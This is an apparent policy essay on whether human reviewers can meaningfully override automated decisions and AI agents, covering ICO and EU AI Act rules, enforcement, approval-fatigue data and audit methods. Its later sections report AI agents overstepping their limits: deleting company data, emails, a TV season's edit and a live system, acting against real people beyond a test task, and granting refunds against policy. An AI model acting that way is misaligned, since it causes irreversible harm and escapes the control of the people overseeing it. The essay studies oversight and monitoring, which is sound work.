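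The list covers information and skill but not time or protection from penalty, which are also parts of practical authority. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO's earlier view that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalized for an override. The new list isn't exhaustive, so the ICO could still take both into account, but an employer who works through it item by item might never check how many minutes a reviewer has for each case.

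The ICO's consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026, and the text was still marked as a draft in July. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, before a statutory code of practice.

### What the regulator found in recruitment

The ICO also engaged with over 30 employers about their use of hiring software, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its report, that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

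In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and a manager has been trained to review all of the scores. She reads the green applications carefully, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. One hiring round can therefore contain both human and automated decisions.

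The findings don't show how common the problem is, because the ICO doesn't say how many of the employers had it and the group was small. In a separate survey that the ICO cites, 37% of 1,000 British recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

Employers can now either give every candidate a real review or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. Reviewing 1,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, and employers buy these tools to avoid that work. Many will probably choose the safeguards. That would be more honest than a token review, but it would give the hiring manager no more say over the red candidates.

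### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies that supply high-risk systems and on "deployers", the organizations that use them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of public administration.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the Act's text, requires suppliers to provide a system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limits, interpret its outputs and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and "otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, in turn, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

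This comes closer than Article 22 to requiring practical authority. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, and it is hard to say that a case manager has authority if she will lose her job for using it. But the Act doesn't say either of these things explicitly.

The EU AI Act doesn't require the overseer to be the person who handles the case. A benefits agency could appoint a small team at headquarters and leave its caseworkers with no power to override. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organize its own staff. People who think the organization should catch errors may welcome this flexibility, but it means the Act doesn't guarantee frontline staff any authority to override.

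The wording also raises doubts about some designs that limit overrides. Overseers must be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation", which is hard to reconcile with a monthly cap. A one-way override has a similar problem, since an officer who may only raise a score can't correct one that is too high. But Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and an organization could argue that a limit that protects people in danger is appropriate. Requiring written reasons is easier to defend, because the overseer can still override every output she thinks is wrong.

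At least two competent people must separately verify a face match or other remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate. Even without an exemption, a second person who compares the same photographs may add little, as the Detroit lineup showed.

The Act also covers less software than Article 22. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The income averaging behind Robodebt was simple arithmetic, so the Act probably wouldn't cover it, despite the harm it caused.

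### What the 2026 amendment changed

These duties were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were late.

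Many existing systems have even more time to comply. The high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. If VioGén-2 counts as an AI system under the Act and its design doesn't change significantly, Spain's police could have until then.

The amendment also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, which covers staff who use any AI system. Organizations previously had to do what they could to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies. The amendment did not change the separate requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent and trained.

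Weakening the literacy rule may matter less than delaying the duties that would have required employers to give overseers authority as well as training. Even thorough training leaves many errors uncorrected.

### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but California's privacy regulator has written similar rules for businesses. They apply from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo, and cover important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is clear, but the rules don't cover public agencies, so they would not help a caseworker in a county benefits office.

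California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Cigna's doctors reportedly signed off such denials in 1.2 seconds each, which is hardly enough time to do this.

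The act doesn't specifically prohibit targets like the ones naviHealth reportedly set, so a doctor could read every file and still feel pressure to agree with the AI. The act's reach is also limited because federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the insurance at issue in the UnitedHealth lawsuit.

An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and trained operators for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. Agencies can waive these requirements in some circumstances. The memorandum is an internal government instruction, so an employee whose manager ignores it has no obvious way to enforce it.

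None of these rules directly protects a worker who overrides an AI output. A 2021 California bill, AB 858, would have let hospital staff who provide direct patient care override health software when their professional judgement and the patient's interests called for it. It would also have barred employers from retaliating, but it did not become law.

A union contract could also protect staff who override AI outputs. If a hospital disciplined a nurse for rejecting a sepsis alert, her union could take the case to an arbitrator, who might order the hospital to withdraw the penalty. The nurse would not have to wait for a regulator to act, and the hospital would have to justify the penalty. But a contract covers only unionized workplaces, and the arbitrator would still have to decide whether her override was reasonable.

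### How to prove that a reviewer had authority

To enforce any of these rules, regulators need a way to tell real authority from authority on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough for Article 26.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor can use a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice and correct wrong outputs. A checklist is cheap, but an organization can pass it even if its overseers catch no errors. Tests provide evidence of how overseers perform, but they need expert staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace.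 Langer and colleagues suggest testing when a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

An override rate could be a convenient compromise because the software already records it, but it seems better used as a warning sign than as a legal minimum. In 2019, the ICO treated routine agreement as a warning sign only where reviewers could not show that they had really assessed the outputs. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, a perfect reviewer will override 1% of its outputs, so a legal minimum of 5% would force her to reject correct ones.

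A higher override rate doesn't prove much either. Suppose a hiring tool marks 100 candidates green and 300 red. A manager reads the green applications, rejects 30, and rejects all the red candidates unread. She has departed from the tool in 30 of 400 cases, or 7.5%, about 13 times the rate in the Polish job centres, but 300 people got no review. A regulator would have to look at the rate for each kind of output separately.

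| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Job description or organizational chart | Formal authority | The Polish counsellors had formal authority too |
| Training record | That the reviewer took a course | She may still miss most errors |
| Override rate for each kind of output | Which outputs nobody changes | An accurate tool also produces a low rate |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether a real review was possible | A careful reviewer may still feel obliged to agree |
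| Targets and staff appraisals | Whether an override counts against staff | Informal pressure may leave no record |
| Planted errors | Whether staff correct wrong outputs | Staff may be more careful if they suspect a test |

Planted errors would be especially useful in a legal dispute, because a regulator doesn't need a precise success rate to show that a safeguard has failed. Suppose reviewers correct none of 20 planted errors. Their true correction rate is then very likely below about 14%:

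1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The regulator would still need to know why reviewers failed to override the errors. It could ask them to privately mark every output they thought was wrong. If they marked 12 of the 20 errors but overrode none, they could spot most of the errors, but something in the workplace kept them from acting. If they marked only two, they needed better information, more time or more training.

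Records may disappear before anyone asks for them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Robodebt's online system ran for more than three years before the government stopped using income averaging, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would have lost most of the evidence by then.

### Enforcement so far

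The largest penalty under Article 22 concerned decisions made without a human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022 (Xinhua, 2026, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*).

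*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber's software blocked drivers with no human review. The regulator therefore did not have to decide how much power a reviewer needs. Uber has appealed.

An earlier case against the same company came closer to the question of staff authority. Uber told a Dutch court that its staff had decided to deactivate several drivers it suspected of fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The ruling shows that a court will examine a company's claim that people were involved. But the dispute was about whether staff had really assessed the cases, not whether they were free to disagree with the system.

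No prominent case has yet depended on that second question. One may come from recruitment. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that European regulators have chosen recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027. An employer in such a case could often produce a hiring manager, a written policy and a training certificate. The regulator would then have to show that the manager still had no real chance to keep a candidate in the running once the software had marked them red.

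## Whether the lessons carry over to AI agents inside organizations

A hiring manager who disagrees with a red rating can usually keep the candidate in the running, because the software does nothing until she clicks. An AI agent takes several steps in a row, so it may already have sent the rejection and offered the interview to someone else. Almost everything known about overrides comes from software that produces one score or alert at a time. The evidence on agents is newer and comes mostly from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agent actions taken through the AI company's developer interface.

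### A refund agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop gives an AI agent 2,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, decides, sends any payment and writes to the customer. A customer service worker can refuse an action before it takes effect, stop the agent while it is running, reverse an action afterwards or escalate the case to someone with more authority. The first three are overrides. Escalation leads to an override only if the person who receives the case disagrees with the agent's decision.

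| Stage | What the worker could do | What gets in her way |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the request and looks up the order | Stop it if it has opened the wrong account | She is probably not watching |
| It checks the policy and decides | Refuse the decision if it waits for approval, or escalate a doubtful case | She relies on a summary that the agent wrote |
| It sends the payment | Stop the payments that would follow | Each payment takes seconds |
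| It writes to the customer | Reverse the decision and write again | The customer may have spent the money or given up |

A benefits office could use the same steps for claims, but reversing a mistake there is harder, because paying a missed month's benefit later doesn't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

One person could not check every step. At six steps for each of 2,000 requests a day, the agent would take 12,000 actions. Reviewing each one for 20 seconds would take about 67 hours a day, which would require nine full-time workers. If only refunds above $100 needed approval, and they made up a tenth of requests, one person could spend two minutes on each. The agent would then settle the other 1,800 requests before anyone reviewed them.

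A worker who oversees an AI agent may also know less than one who reviews a score. Allegheny County's hotline staff had read a new report that the score left out, whereas the AI refund agent has read the customer's message and the whole order history. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows less than her subordinate does best to approve what the subordinate proposes. Extending this to workers who oversee AI agents is an inference from the model, and nobody has tested it on refund clerks.

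Agencies may face more requests while having less capacity for human review. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 possible cases in which AI helped produce a surge of requests to government. Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

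### Too many approval requests

Of these lessons, alert fatigue has the best evidence of carrying over to AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate can't show that users were careless. The same is true of the 95% acceptance rate in Spain.

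Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Some of that decline may have occurred because the testers who got through the most requests were also the ones who clicked fastest. Real developers may be more careful, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it wanted to replace the requests with an automated check.

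That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it let through. Together they would have stopped:

937 + 6 = 943 of 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, even less than their average, so they would have added about half a percentage point. People who saw only a few doubtful cases might pay closer attention, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, so the check's precision is unknown.

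Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. Plans come up far less often than commands, and they concern what the user wants done, on which she is more reliable than the software. Many of these rejections may be changes of mind rather than corrections of errors. Still, the contrast with commands suggests that the refund worker would be more useful reviewing the agent's plan for a batch of similar requests than approving payments one by one.

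### Defaults that people switch off

The default favoured the software in the Polish job centres, whereas Claude Code originally did nothing without the user's approval. By June 2026, however, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. People may not keep a default that protects them if it interrupts them all day.

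Anthropic began changing the default in August 2026. The automated check now reviews each action, and the software goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and an AI model graded the harm.

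Defaults matter for agents too, but people who drop approvals do not necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from refusing actions to stopping the agent. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Nobody checked whether people interrupted at the right moments.

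The agent can also escalate a case itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. A shop might have its agent escalate any request where the customer's story conflicts with the order. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic judged only 0.8% of agents' actions irreversible. This figure offers the shop little reassurance, because its refund agent emails the customer in every case, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

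### Speed targets and reluctance to refuse

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each of them got accepted. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of them.

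The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

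Out of every 100 changes in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By the end, 310 changes were coming in for each of those 100, and 32% had none:

310 × 0.32 ≈ 99

The number of changes that nobody reviewed had therefore grown about ninefold, even though people were reviewing more than twice as many as before.

This is good evidence that workload weakens review when agents do the work, but much weaker evidence that a speed target makes people reluctant to refuse. Output barely changed when the target was announced and rose mainly as developers used AI more, so a company without a target might see the same thing. The share of changes that got merged also fell from 91% to 85%, so reviewers didn't start accepting everything. A target for agreeing with the software, like the one naviHealth reportedly set, would probably do more harm, but nobody has tested one with agents.

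The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This could support keeping human intervention rare, since it may mean that the missing reviews would have caught little. But He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause problems. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so it is not typical.

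*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for most of it. Among people who run whole fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so some of them were already skipping review.

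There is little data of this kind for customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had replaced much of its customer service with AI. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in the decision and that quality had suffered, according to Fortune (2025). His remark doesn't show whether staff had noticed the bad answers or could have changed them.

### When nobody could stop the agent in time

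*AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes how the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, watched a coding agent delete the company's data. He had full authority to intervene, but the deletion took nine seconds and he could do nothing to stop it.

ICAEW also describes how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting on a full inbox. The inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show in October 2026. The agent was running unsupervised with access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised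 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

These anecdotes can't show how often agents go wrong, because prevented deletions rarely make the news. They do show that a right to stop an agent is of little use without time to exercise it. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that software companies have begun to sell "kill switches" for agents. A switch that relies on a person would not have saved PocketOS, but a backup would have, and so would an agent without permission to delete.

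The shop could also wait, say, an hour before telling a customer about a refusal, which would give a worker a chance to notice if the agent had suddenly begun refusing everyone. A benefits office should delay only cuts and penalties. Such delays seem sensible, but no trial has tested them with agents.

Stopping an AI agent works better for limiting a problem than for preventing the first harm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. The institute then tightened the agents' internet access, added real-time monitoring, and resumed most testing by October. A shop that suspends its refund agent would need people to handle refunds, just as hospitals need a plan before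 they switch off an alert.

### Who answers for what an agent did

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let an AI coding agent called Kiro change a system. The agent deleted and recreated the system's environment, interrupting a service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer, who did not need a second person's approval.

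Amazon disputes much of this. It calls the incident "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and says that a person or any other tool with those permissions could have done the same. That may well be true, but Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. Calling the problem user error while changing the rules for everyone comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, though neither account mentions any punishment for the engineer.

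Amazon's retail website had several serious outages within a week in March 2026. The company said only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Those engineers may catch some errors, but they could soon have as many changes to approve as the reviewers studied by He and colleagues.

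Workers can also be held accountable for decisions they had no power over. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers and found that the software played one of three roles. It assisted doctors, who kept the final decision. It decided on loans, and bankers then had to explain the decisions to customers. In offices, restaurants and supply chains, it directed the work, and workers who departed from its directions had to justify doing so. Lee and colleagues call the mismatch in the last two roles "accountability-authority asymmetry".

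The refund worker would be in the bankers' position whenever an angry customer called. Some bankers described customers whose bankruptcies came from medical bills or natural disasters, but their software gave them few ways to record those causes. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who want a person to one within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The call will be useful only if that person has the power to change the decision.

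The third role resembles the Polish default. A recruiting director said that departing from the recommendation "feels like the decision that needs defending". But a supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. Agents could make that problem worse, because their later steps build on earlier ones. If a worker reverses a refund after the agent has restocked the item and closed the account, the records may no longer match.

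The study included only 16 people, so it can't show how common any of this is. Much of the software made loan decisions, drew up schedules or helped to read scans, which is very different from an agent that plans its own steps. Applying the lesson about blame to agents is therefore mostly inference, with Amazon as one disputed example.

### A record of what people changed and whether they were right

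Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes an AI customer service agent that gave one customer a refund against company policy. After the customer left a glowing review, the agent began to grant such refunds more freely. Kyndryl sells help with controlling agents, and the story comes without figures, so it is only an illustration. A worker reviewing cases one at a time could easily miss this kind of error, because each refund seems like a small kindness.

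A regular sample would expose it quickly. Suppose the share of wrong refund decisions rises from 2% to 6%, and an auditor re-examines 100 random cases a day. Before the change, she finds five or more errors on about 5% of days. Afterwards she does so on about 72% of days, and the chance that two days pass without such a result is only:

0.28 × 0.28 ≈ 8%

Overrides of AI agents also need to be recorded, and in one respect the record is easier to keep. An auditor can compare a refund with the order and the policy and usually tell who was right, which is rarely possible with a VioGén score. The shop could therefore calculate override precision separately for refusals, stops and reversals. It would also need to check a sample of the decisions that staff left alone to find what they had missed.

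Neither Anthropic's data on interruptions nor the software company's count of reversed changes goes that far. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) advises American state and local agencies to maintain an accessible audit trail for their AI agents, with clear oversight and ownership. This advice is sound but untested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so people may also learn less from logs in future.

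### What each view would ask for

Supporters of a protected right would want a named person on every shift who can stop the agent without asking a manager and without risking a penalty. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's duty to give overseers authority points the same way. Anthropic's experiment makes it doubtful that this person would notice most single errors, but she may not need to. Suppose a needless one-hour stop costs the shop $200 in delays and complaints, and an hour of an undetected fault costs $3,800. By the rule for when overriding helps, she should stop the agent if her chance of being right is above:

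200 / (200 + 3,800) = 5%

The figures are invented, but pausing an agent briefly will often do less harm than hundreds of wrong decisions, so it makes sense to give frontline staff more freedom to stop an agent than to change its individual decisions.

People who want overrides to be rare and reviewed would leave routine actions to an automated check. Staff would approve only large or irreversible actions, and an auditor would review their decisions. The strongest test result supports this view, but it comes from Anthropic's experiment, which covered only dangerous computer commands. An unfair refusal is harder to recognize than a command to delete a database, so a check built to catch dangerous commands may miss unfair refusals.

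People who hold the organization responsible would ask for proof before the agent handles a real customer. The shop could run the agent on closed cases, plant errors to see which ones staff catch, and confirm that someone can stop it and restore the data. Amazon's peer review and the AI Security Institute's tighter controls each came after an incident, and testing like this might have shown the need for them earlier. No published evidence compares organizations that tested their agents this way with those that did not.

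Proof of this kind also goes out of date faster for an agent than for a risk score. A test of VioGén-2 stays valid until the ministry changes the questionnaire or the cases change. A supplier may replace the model behind a refund agent several times a year, and if Amla's account is right, the agent's behaviour can shift even when the model stays the same. The shop would have to repeat its tests after each model change and keep sampling in between.
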